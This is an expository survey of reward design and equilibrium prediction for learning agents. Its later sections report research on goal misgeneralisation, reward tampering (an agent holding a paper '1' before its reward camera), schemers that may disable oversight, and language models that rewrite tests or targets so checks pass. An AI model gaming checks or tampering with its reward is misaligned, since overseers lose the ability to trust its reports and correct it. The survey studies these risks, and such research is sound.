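Abboud and Gal used the idea to replace infrequent rewards with a learned reward that arrives at every step. Their method trains a reward model on pairs of recorded stretches of play, much as MARP does. They tested it on groups of 8, 16 and 32 agents that had to reach a series of targets on a grid without colliding. The original reward arrived only every 20 steps. Over ten seeds, agents with the learned reward generally did better than agents with the original reward alone or with potential-based shaping, especially in larger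 groups. When the original reward arrived at every step, the learned reward gave no advantage.

The theorem cannot explain this success, because the learned ranking was only approximate. The model compared stretches of 16 steps, and some of them contained no original reward by which to rank them. The method also had a typical failure when agents explored too little. The original reward gave an agent 0.01 each time it entered a cell on its planned route, so the agent could collect it every other step by moving back and forth. The reward model then learned from these repetitive recordings and reinforced the behavior. More exploration reduced the problem. A potential based on distance would have subtracted on each step back the reward it gave for each step forward.

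### Moving the threshold in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, a designer can change how likely each of the two equilibria is without removing either, for example by lowering the reward for a hare from 3 to 1.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 1 | 1 |

Hunting stag now has the higher expected reward when $4p > 1$, where $p$ is the probability that the partner hunts stag, so the threshold for $p$ falls from $3/4$ to $1/4$. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both still equilibria.

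The change also keeps the order of the payoffs, since a hare is still worth more than 0 and less than 4. But in the equilibrium where both hunters randomise, the chance that each chooses stag falls from 75% to 25%. Abboud and Gal's conclusion about the whole set of Nash equilibria can fail when agents randomise, and it fails here.

After the change in reward, log-linear learning with a noise level of 0.5 leads both hunters to choose stag about 98% of the time. Before the change, it led both to choose hare about 98% of the time. Under the replicator dynamic, the share of starting points that lead to stag rises from about 16% to 84%. A designer who knows only that the hunters start at a random point can now predict fairly confidently that they will end up choosing stag.

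The designer still can't rule out that both hunters will hunt hare. With a noise level of 0.1, a hunter whose partner hunts hare switches to stag only about once in 22,000 revisions, so a pair that starts out hunting hare may keep doing so throughout training. Each would then get 1 instead of the 3 they got before. To remove the hare equilibrium, the designer would have to make a hare worth less than the 0 that a lone stag hunter gets, which would make hunting stag dominant.

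### Difference rewards

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a way to give each agent in a team its own reward without setting the agents against one another. As Ritz and colleagues explain, it compares the team's reward with what the team would have earned if the agent had taken some default action. Write $G(a)$ for the team's reward from joint action $a$, and $c_i$ for agent $i$'s default action, such as doing nothing. The difference reward is

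$$D_i(a) = G(a) - G(c_i, a_{-i}).$$

The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ does. If the agent switches from $a_i$ to $b_i$, its gain is therefore

$$D_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - D_i(a) = G(b_i, a_{-i}) - G(a),$$

which is exactly the team's gain. The team reward is a potential for the new game, so the results on potential games apply.

In Pigou's example, where selfish drivers all took the congestible road, suppose the default action is to stay at home. When a fraction $x$ of drivers uses that road, one more driver spends $x$ hours on it and delays the others by a total of $x$ hours. The driver's difference reward is therefore $-2x$, compared with $-1$ on the other road. Drivers use the congestible road only until $2x = 1$, which is the planner's solution.

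Giving every driver the total travel time as its reward would align them just as well, but with thousands of drivers, each would find it hard to detect the effect of its own choice. The difference reward removes most of the noise from the other drivers' choices.

To calculate the subtracted term, the designer needs a formula or simulator for what would have happened under the default action. The alignment can also fail in a Markov game if the designer applies the formula separately at each step. The subtracted term depends on the current state, which the agent's earlier actions affect, so an agent might gain by creating states where the default action would do badly. To avoid this, the designer would have to compare entire sequences of events.

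Difference rewards do not remove bad equilibria of the team reward. Suppose two stag hunters each care about their combined payoff, which is 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they choose differently. Both hunting hare is still an equilibrium, because either hunter who switched alone would lower the payoff from 6 to 3. Difference rewards do help under log-linear learning, which favours the joint action with the highest potential. With difference rewards, that action is also the best one for the team, and at a noise level of 0.5 both hunters would hunt stag about 98% of the time.

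### Reward transfer

In reward transfer, each agent keeps part of its reward and passes on the rest. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, ask how much an agent can keep while cooperation is still dominant for everyone. In the simplest version, each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ and divides the rest equally among the others, so that agent $i$ ends up with

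$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and gives the rest to its partner. If the partner cooperates, an agent gets $3s + 3(1-s) = 3$ by cooperating and $5s + 0(1-s) = 5s$ by defecting, so cooperating is better when $s < 0.6$. If the partner defects, the agent gets $0s + 5(1-s)$ by cooperating and $s + (1-s) = 1$ by defecting, so cooperating is better when $s < 0.8$. Both conditions hold, and cooperation is dominant, once each agent keeps less than 60% of its own reward.

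| Own action, partner's action | Keep 100% | Keep 70% | Keep 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A transfer that is too small can make prediction harder. When agents keep 70% of their own reward, each does better by defecting if its partner cooperates and by cooperating if its partner defects. The game then has two pure-strategy equilibria, with a different agent defecting in each. The designer could predict the original outcome, though it was a bad one, but can no longer predict which agent will defect.

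With more agents, equal sharing can require each agent to give away most of its reward. Willis and colleagues describe a ring in which each agent gains 1 by defecting and gives 3 to one neighbour by cooperating. Three agents can each keep up to 60% of their rewards, but ten can keep only 25%, because most of what they give away goes to agents whose actions don't affect them. If each agent instead gives a share only to the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it, it can keep 75% however large the ring is.

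The paper's method finds such arrangements by solving a linear program with one condition for every agent and every combination of the other agents' actions. For 20 agents, that is more than ten million conditions. The designer also has to know all the payoffs.

Equal sharing cannot always determine which equilibrium agents reach. In one of the paper's examples, three agents do best as a group when exactly two cooperate. Equal sharing can make all three such outcomes equilibria, but it treats the agents alike, so it cannot determine which one defects. If the designer chooses the defector in advance, unequal transfers can make the outcome in which that agent defects dominant.

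A designer who writes every agent's reward can include the transfers. Agents with different owners would need a binding contract and a currency they value equally. They might also refuse to sign. In Chicken, for example, a driver who expects the other to swerve can already get the highest payoff and has no reason to share it. The method maximises the total reward but doesn't determine how to divide it fairly.

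### Reward transfer with trained agents

In a Markov game, a designer usually cannot list the payoffs of all policies. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated the threshold by training agents. They first trained selfish agents with PPO, then lowered the share of reward each agent kept in stages and continued training. Their estimate was the largest share at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they had measured. Each experiment used five random seeds.

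In a seven-agent version of Harvest, the selfish agents stripped the apple patches. The group averaged 295 apples per episode when each agent kept a 0.33 share of its own reward and gave the rest to the others, and 540 when each kept 0.29. The researchers place the threshold between these values. At 0.29, an agent still gives its own apples about two and a half times the weight of any other agent's. Under a full team reward, it would keep one seventh, or about 0.14.

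In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if some agent cleans a river. The estimated threshold was between 0.25 and 0.29 with a lenient statistical cut-off of 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, it would have been between 0.29 and 0.33. In one recorded run, an agent ended up cleaning full-time. It picked no apples, and its reward came from its share of the others' rewards.

The threshold also depends on where training starts. When it started with agents that had trained alone, groups that kept slightly more than the threshold still learned to cooperate, though more slowly. The estimates are therefore best read as the share at which selfish groups recover, which is a harder test.

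Reward transfer did not help in Externality Mushrooms, a game in which five agents can eat red mushrooms, which give the eater 1, or green ones, which give 2 divided among everyone. Further tests showed that the game was not a social dilemma, although a designer would expect one from these numbers because the eater gets only 0.4 from a green mushroom. The rewards alone were misleading because the incentive depended on how the state changed. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and an agent benefits when others later eat the green ones. Selfish agents could therefore gain by eating green, although agents trained with PPO learned this only when the researchers added agents to the game one at a time.

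### Searching for the right payments

When agents already have aims of their own, a designer may be able to influence them only through payments or charges. In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019) use simulated agents to search for suitable payments or charges. The designer proposes a set of payments, trains the simulated agents until their behaviour settles, and scores the result. Bayesian optimisation, a method suited to trials that take a lot of time or computation, then uses the scores so far to choose the next set. HetGPS also adjusts rewards between rounds of training, but Mguni and colleagues search for payments that produce a particular outcome.

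They tested this on traffic. In Braess's paradox, every driver takes a shortcut, and all of them are slower as a result. The search found tolls that spread the traffic evenly. On a network of 8 junctions and 13 roads based on part of London, it placed tolls on three roads after 150 rounds, and the drivers' total reward rose significantly. Each round required retraining the simulated drivers.

The designer needs to know the agents' own rewards, or have a good approximation, and the theory covers only Markov potential games. Adding the same payment function to every agent's reward keeps such a game a potential game, because the designer can add the payment to the potential too. The equilibria do not in general change continuously with the payments, although the paper argues that they do, which would make the search easier. In the stag hunt with the original payoffs, if the designer charges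 both hunters for catching a stag together, that equilibrium disappears as soon as the charge exceeds 1, so a tiny change in payments can cause a large change in behaviour.

The simulated agents may also settle on one equilibrium while the real ones settle on another. Mguni and colleagues propose a version that considers only reward changes, such as potential-based shaping, that keep the original equilibria, and searches for one that leads agents to the best equilibrium. It would still depend on the real agents learning much as the simulated ones do.

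### Taxes and agents that adapt to them

In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained the designer as well as the agents. The agents were simulated workers with different skills who gathered materials, traded and built houses. The designer was a planner that learned to set income tax rates, and its reward combined productivity with equality. By that measure, the learned taxes did 16% better than a well-known formula from tax economics.

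Some workers learned to reduce their tax by alternating between periods of high and low income. This works when the rate on additional income falls as income rises. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 10 coins in each period and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 10 coins in each of two periods pays 8 in total, while one who earns nothing in the first period and 20 in the second pays 5. An analyst could have worked this out from the tax schedule, but only by considering income over several periods.

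The planner trained against workers who could use this trick, so it could learn taxes that worked well despite it. The result does not show how well the taxes would work if workers used a strategy that none had discovered in the simulation. The planner and the workers also adapt to each other, so the designer has to wait for both to settle before making a prediction.

### Payments that steer learning agents

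A designer can sometimes change which equilibrium agents reach by promising payments that it rarely has to make. In the original stag hunt, suppose the designer promises 4 to any hunter who hunts stag while the partner hunts hare. Hunting stag then earns 4 whatever the partner does, while hunting hare earns 3, so stag is dominant. When both hunters choose stag, the designer pays nothing because neither is hunting stag alone.

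The designer's total payment depends on how quickly the hunters learn. With the payments included, a hunter earns exactly 1 less per round by hunting hare than by hunting stag, so the hunter's regret equals the number of rounds in which it hunted hare. If each hunter has a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds, the designer has made at most 200 payments, totaling no more than 800, or 0.08 per round. If average regret goes to zero, so does the average payment per round.

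Brian Hu Zhang, Gabriele Farina and colleagues studied this approach for a much wider range of games in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023). They prove that a designer can steer no-regret learners with average payments that shrink to zero, but not with a fixed total budget. Learners could ignore a fixed sum forever, because forgoing it would not affect their average regret in the long run. In games with several moves, a designer who sees only the agents' moves, and not their full policies, may have to increase the largest payment over time, even though the average payment still shrinks.

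These results apply to agents whose average regret goes to zero, whatever learning rule they use. The designer doesn't need to know that rule, but must know the agents' payoffs well enough to set the payments, and must give the agents the payments promised. There is no general guarantee that average regret goes to zero for neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, so a designer would have to measure it during training before relying on the prediction.

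## Whether trained agents pursue the reward they were trained on

Payments can steer agents only if the agents respond to them. More generally, every prediction so far takes the payoffs in the table from the written reward and depends on trained agents acting as if they want to maximize it. But a training algorithm uses the reward to adjust an agent, which usually receives none after training. The agent's aim, meaning whatever its choices keep leading to when circumstances change, may differ from the reward. Researchers disagree about how likely this is and what the agent would aim for instead.

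### Agents that learned to go right

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used PPO to train agents on varied levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent in new conditions keeps its skills but appears to use them for something other than the reward.

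To test whether the agents had learned to head for the end wall or simply to go right, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it passed through. PPO also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent passed through. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so a designer who wanted to replace the written reward with the agent's "real" aim might not find a single aim.

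The reward function was correct throughout. In training, reaching the coin and going right earned the same reward, so the agents could not learn from experience which was the goal, much as we could not infer a driver's full reward from one observed equilibrium in Chicken.

When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents reached it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that got an agent to reach the coin by letting it keep learning in the new levels without reward. The problem was harder to fix in a related maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner. The agents relied on the cheese's location until the area where it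 could appear was quite large. A designer also has to know which features to vary, which is easier in a game built to separate two of them.

### Reward as a training signal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives a general argument for expecting trained agents to pursue something other than reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever produced that behaviour, such as routines for recognising and grasping trash. The robot may later work out that the button produces reward, but training has not strengthened pressing it. If the robot aims to put trash away, it also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

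Turner argues that selecting agents that collect a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but most people do not make that their main aim. Some learning algorithms provably reach the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that the conditions of these proofs do not hold in the real world, because agents there cannot safely try everything.

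The essay covers methods such as PPO that do not learn a model of the environment. Turner says he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. This gap is significant because such a model has already been trained on text about reward, so reinforcement learning may strengthen thoughts about how to get it.

Even if Turner is right, the written reward may predict behaviour well under training conditions. An agent that wants trash put away and an agent that wants reward do the same thing as long as putting trash away is the only way to get reward.

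### Agents that seek the reward itself

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a very different conclusion about highly capable agents. A popular account of the argument, The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, describes a box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. So far, the reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. A rational agent that is unsure which one determines its reward should test them if it can do so easily, for instance by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward will then match the number on the paper, and from that point on the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

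Cohen and colleagues argue that such an agent would keep using more energy to protect the camera, and that people would not survive the competition for energy. This assumes, among other things, that the agent can gain that much power and would beat humans in a contest for it. The argument about the camera doesn't need those assumptions, but it does assume that the agent has no strong built-in preference for the idea that the box matters.

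The two arguments are about different agents. Cohen and colleagues start with an agent that chooses actions to maximise the reward it expects, and Turner doubts that training generally produces one. Whether it does probably depends on the training tasks. Suppose an agent has to play many unfamiliar games, and only the score shows what counts as winning. To do well, it has to find out what raises the score and then do that, so training strengthens something close to reward-seeking. PPO does not prevent this, because a network trained with it can learn to plan internally.

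### Designing rewards with learned aims in mind

In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future reinforcement learning agents, considers agents that judge plans with a learned value function, which estimates future reward. The value function can disagree with the reward function about a plan the agent has never tried. For example, many people avoid an addictive drug because they expect to become addicted, although taking it would be rewarding. Byrnes thinks the agent may keep aims its designer did not intend if training corrects the value function too little, and may exploit every error in the reward if training makes the value function fit the reward too closely. He does not claim to have a solution.

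*We need a field of Reward Function Design* argues that researchers neglect the choice of reward. It estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and that the rest covers how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can completely change what an agent learns. For example, if a designer swaps the rewards for winning and losing at Othello, the same algorithm learns to lose.

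Byrnes also points out that a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a lie gains an agent 1 and the penalty is 5, but checks catch only one lie in ten. Lying then gains $1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ on average. A designer who listed the penalty in a payoff table as a certain loss of 5 would predict honesty, but the reward the agent actually receives favours lying. The designer therefore has to start from the reward the system actually delivers, and then ask whether the agent's aim matches it.

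Byrnes writes mainly about future agents that get their abilities from reinforcement learning. He considers them much harder to align than current language models, so his argument is weaker evidence about those models.

### Predicting which motivations training selects

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed another approach in 2025, the behavioral selection model. It is used to work out which patterns of thinking are most likely to influence the deployed system because of the actions they cause in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post by one of them, describes three main candidates for these patterns.

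| Pattern | What it aims at | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Surviving selection, or something close to it such as reward | Finds new ways to get reward when they become available |
| Schemer | A long-term goal of almost any kind, with good training results as a means to power | May disable oversight or influence how later models turn out |
| Kludge | A collection of things that worked in training, such as flattering the user | Unlikely to pursue very unfamiliar strategies competently |

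If one behavior earns the most reward in training, all three patterns lead to it. A designer therefore cannot tell from the training record which pattern an agent has, even though the patterns may lead to very different behavior later. The model explains why high reward is weak evidence about an agent's aims, but it does not give probabilities for the three patterns. According to the post, the model also leaves out how an AI's reflection might change its motivations, and reflection may turn out to be the main influence on them.

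According to the post, motivations are likely to change during deployment as well, especially if copies of an AI communicate more effectively with one another. A designer could not then treat the payoff table as fixed, because interacting would affect what the agents valued.

### Reward hacking in language models

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task that the designer intended. When a language model does this, it doesn't show that the model wants reward, because a kludge would do the same. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied how reward hacking arises. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example $3 \times 7 + 5 = 26$. Each model received one file containing the puzzle and another containing the test, and could edit both. It earned the main reward if the test passed, so it could cheat by making the test always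 pass or by changing the target to a number it could reach. The researchers separately checked each answer against the original puzzle.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model. They kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that were cheats. After this, reinforcement learning on the same reward led several of the models to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation, while Llama3.1-8B still almost never did.

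Under the written reward, cheating was the best policy for all eight models from the start, because a rewritten test passes even on puzzles a model cannot solve. A designer who assumed the models would maximise reward would have predicted that all eight would cheat, but six stayed honest. The results fit Turner's account better, since a few examples seem to have introduced a behaviour that the reward could then strengthen. The six honest models might still have discovered cheating with longer training.

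The researchers also tested sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. All three small models started cheating later with 5%. This makes it more likely that the cheats themselves, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the change. The examples may also have affected how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, while a smaller model that had discovered cheating without any examples always changed the target.

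Khalifa and colleagues report that cheating also carried over to other coding tasks, where another language model judged what counted as cheating. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) finds that a change to training can prevent such behaviour from spreading. After reinforcement learning with a grader that models could fool, one model cheated in 49.8% of its answers to coding tasks under a matched prompt that cast it as a programmer. Adding regularisation suppressed the cheating under every prompt tested and kept the gain in accuracy, without changing the task's reward.

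It is less clear whether learning to cheat also gives a model harmful aims in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, the same as a version that had not learned to cheat. The paper also reports tests for deception and concludes that reward hacking does cause some misaligned behaviour. Inside the model, a feature that the paper associates with a toxic persona was more active. A designer who sees an agent exploit one grader therefore has reason to expect it to exploit similar ones, but has much weaker grounds for predicting how it will treat other agents.

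### An invented example with two hunters

Langosco and colleagues note that multi-agent systems do not fit naturally into their definition of goal misgeneralisation. An invented example shows why one agent's goal can matter for the others. In the original stag hunt, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3. Suppose agent 2 has learned to value a hare at 5, perhaps because its training partners never hunted stag, so it was rewarded only for catching hares. Agent 1 still has the original values. The table shows what each outcome is worth to agent 2.

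| | Agent 1 hunts stag | Agent 1 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 hunts stag | 4 | 0 |
| Agent 2 hunts hare | 5 | 5 |

Agent 2 now always hunts hare. Agent 1 would get 0 by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare, so its best response is to hunt hare. A designer who predicted the better equilibrium from the written rewards would be wrong about both agents, although only Agent 2 has an unexpected aim.

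The designer may not be able to tell what went wrong, because both hunting hare is also an equilibrium of the written game, with a deviation gain of zero for each agent. One test is to pair agent 2 with a partner that always hunts stag and let agent 2 adapt. If agent 2 keeps hunting hare, it is getting a written reward of 3 when it could get 4.

If a designer blamed equilibrium selection and again promised 4 to anyone who hunts stag alone, agent 1 would hunt stag, since it gets only 3 for a hare. Agent 2 would still prefer a hare, which is worth 5 to it, so the designer would pay 4 in every round instead of the almost nothing they expected. The guarantee of small average payments does not apply because agent 2's regret, measured in written rewards, grows by 1 per round.

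Smaller differences matter too. If agent 2 valued a hare at 3.6, it would hunt stag only when it expected its partner to do so more than 90% of the time, instead of 75%.

A designer can calculate how far agents' values can differ from the written rewards before a predicted equilibrium might fail. If an agent's predicted action beats its best alternative by $m$, the action remains best as long as the agent's value for each outcome differs from the written reward by less than $m/2$. In the stag equilibrium, $m$ is $4 - 3 = 1$, so the differences must be less than 0.5. In the hare equilibrium, $m$ is 3, so they must be less than 1.5. To use this calculation, the designer still needs evidence of how far the agents' values could be from the written rewards.

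## Experiments with language-model agents given explicit payoffs

In most game experiments with language models, the designer describes the game and its payoffs in a prompt to an already trained model and asks for a move. Unlike a reward in reinforcement learning, a stated payoff does not adjust the model. An agent acts on the payoff only if it treats it as its goal and works out which action best serves that goal. The results about learning dynamics therefore mostly do not apply, but the game still has equilibria, and researchers can check whether the agents play them.

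### Four roles and a payoff table

Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, wrote 53 scenarios about environmental policy, in which four agents each choose once without seeing the others' choices. An industrialist pollutes or produces cleanly, a government regulates or does not, an activist campaigns or does not, and a citizen buys green or cheap products. In 41 scenarios, all four agents taking the green action is a Nash equilibrium, but all four taking the alternative is not. In the other 12, the reverse holds, and the paper calls the equilibrium a tragedy of the commons. In one of these 12, about a debt crisis, the industrialist earns at least 9.5 by polluting and at most 3 by producing cleanly, so polluting is dominant.

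The researchers varied whether the prompt gave agents a persona, which is a short description of a role and its motives. They also varied whether agents saw a table with the payoffs of all 16 joint actions or had to infer the incentives from a story. The models were Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Llama-3.1 with 8 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. In each run, the same model played all four roles. Five repetitions gave 205 runs in the green scenarios and 60 in the tragedy scenarios for each model and condition.

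With personas, the agents almost never reached the tragedy equilibrium, even when they could see the payoff table. Removing the personas made no difference when the payoffs were hidden. When the payoffs were visible, removing the personas led the smaller Qwen model to reach the equilibrium in 65% of runs and the larger one in 90%, while Llama and Mistral still never reached it.

| Model, no personas | Green scenarios, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios, payoffs shown | Tragedy scenarios, payoffs shown |
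|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion | 95.6% | 52.7% | 65% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 96.1% | 16.6% | 90% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 97.6% | 93.2% | 0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 98.0% | 50.2% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of runs in which the joint action was a Nash equilibrium. This measure is strict, because one activist acting against its own payoff can make a run fail even if the other three agents follow theirs. With personas, the models chose green actions 20% to 59% of the time in the tragedy scenarios. Many agents therefore took the higher-payoff action, but all four almost never did so in the same run.

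Agents can also score well on this measure without using their payoffs. In the green scenarios, the agents reached equilibrium most reliably when they could not see the payoffs, probably because the story and the names of the actions already suggested the green choice. Showing the payoff table to agents without personas made equilibrium less common for every model. If the models had been responding to their payoffs, the table should have made equilibrium more common in both kinds of scenario.

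A persona also gives the agent a second goal. The activist's persona describes someone who organises pressure for ambitious climate action. If the payoff table then rewards the activist for staying quiet, the prompt gives the agent conflicting goals, and campaigning is a reasonable way to resolve the conflict. The results are good evidence that a designer cannot predict such agents from the table alone, but weaker evidence that the agents ignored their own interests.

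The paper is also unclear about what the agents without personas were told. According to the main text, they were told only to act strategically. The printed prompt instead tells them to choose on the basis of the payoffs, and according to an appendix, they were told to reason about best responses and Nash equilibria. If the appendix is right, the Qwen models' results of 65% and 90% partly measure how well they follow an instruction to find an equilibrium.

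Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. It reports that 88.6% of the larger Qwen model's equilibria without personas and with visible payoffs were tragedies. But 90% of 60 runs is 54, and 16.6% of 205 runs is 34, so tragedies can make up at most 54 of 88 equilibria, or 61%. According to an appendix, no tragedies occurred. The contrast between the conditions is probably too large to be a reporting error, but the exact shares are unreliable.

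Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tried seven wordings of the personas. With the payoffs unchanged, a scenario produced between 2.2 and 2.4 different outcomes on average, and sometimes as many as five. They attribute this variation to the wording, but their statistical test only compares the models with one another, so it does not separate the effect of wording from the ordinary randomness of a model's answers.

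### Contributions that ignore the risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) changed the payoffs instead of using personas. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds they contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left; otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability $p$.

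If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep $40(1-p)$. The equal split is therefore better for the group when $p > 1/2$, and contributing nothing is better when $p < 1/2$. Even when $p > 1/2$, the payoffs do not determine the outcome, because contributing nothing is still an equilibrium. The clearest test is $p = 0$, where a contribution lowers the player's own payoff and helps nobody.

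The researchers tested five commercial models, with six copies of one model in each game. Four of them contributed roughly the equal share at every positive level of risk. The fifth, Grok 4.20, usually gave away most of its units. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk.

In the original prompt, the researchers wrote that the group "must" reach the target but didn't specify what a player should want. Replacing such phrases with neutral ones had little effect on most models at zero risk. They then added a statement that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows the average number of units each player contributed over the whole game.

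| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

For three of the models, stating the goal removed most of the pointless contributions. It did much less to make their contributions depend on the risk. At 10% risk, Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20 units to avoid an expected loss of 4. A player who strongly dislikes risk might do the same, so this is not clearly a mistake, but no attitude to risk explains contributing when there is no risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to the equal share at high risk. The experiment tested only one wording of the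 goal, so another might work better or worse.

In separate calls, the researchers asked the models whether contributing the equal share or contributing nothing would give a higher average payoff. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but under the original prompt their contributions barely changed. Misunderstanding the game therefore does not fully explain their behaviour. A designer who checked the agents' understanding by asking them questions would have expected their contributions to change with the risk too.

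The researchers also placed each model with five scripted partners. If the partners never contribute, the target is out of reach, and if they always contribute 4, they reach it without the model's help. The best response in both cases is to give nothing, but no model did so throughout. The models played exactly the best response in 186 of the 1,000 scripted games, and in all 186 it was the equal share that most models favoured anyway.

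An agent that doesn't know its partners follow a script may have good reason to contribute in the early rounds, but not once the target is out of reach. When their partners never contributed, Qwen3 still gave an average of 12.1 units after that point and Grok gave 11.1, while the other three models gave almost nothing. The prompt did not display the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of this waste.

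The models responded to their partners. In games where partners gave a fixed amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. Risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%. For a player that always chose the best response, risk would have explained half of the variation.

Mixed groups produced failures that a designer could not have found by testing Gemini only with copies of itself. In groups of six Gemini agents, each agent contributed 2 in almost every round, and no group missed the target. When a Qwen3 agent replaced one of the six, only 11 of 30 groups reached the target. Qwen3 usually contributes nothing in the last round, and the equal split of 2 per agent per round reaches the target exactly, so one missing contribution is enough to make the group fail.

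### Rules that make honesty the best choice

Payoffs predicted behaviour much better in an experiment on matching, where a fixed rule assigns applicants to places. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) gave five applicant agents preferences over five companies, high schools or nurseries. Each agent submitted a ranking, honest or not, and the rule produced the match. The researchers used GPT-5.2 (with reasoning off) and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran 100 trials for each combination of rule, model, setting and set of preferences. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible to find a lie that would get it a better match.

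A rule is strategy-proof if no applicant can do better by submitting a dishonest ranking, whatever the others submit. A designer can then predict that everyone will rank honestly, and can calculate the match from those rankings. In random serial dictatorship, applicants take turns in random order, and each gets its favourite remaining place. In deferred acceptance, each applicant applies to its first choice. Each place provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choices until no one is rejected. Top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect trade their priority at one place for priority at another, is also strategy-proof but harder to follow.

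| Rule | Strategy-proof | Honest rankings from agents | Honest rankings from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% (Gemini) | 56–96% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |

The figures for people come from earlier laboratory experiments. The comparison is closest for the two versions of deferred acceptance, where the agents received the same instructions as the people and the table covers only matching sets of preferences. The efficiency-adjusted version gives some applicants better places, but sometimes lets an applicant gain by lying.

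The agents were more honest than people under the simpler strategy-proof rules. Gemini was less honest under top trading cycles than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, even though only top trading cycles guarantees that honesty is best. GPT showed the opposite pattern. A dominant action therefore seems to predict behavior well when an agent can easily see that it is dominant, and less reliably when seeing this takes several steps of reasoning.

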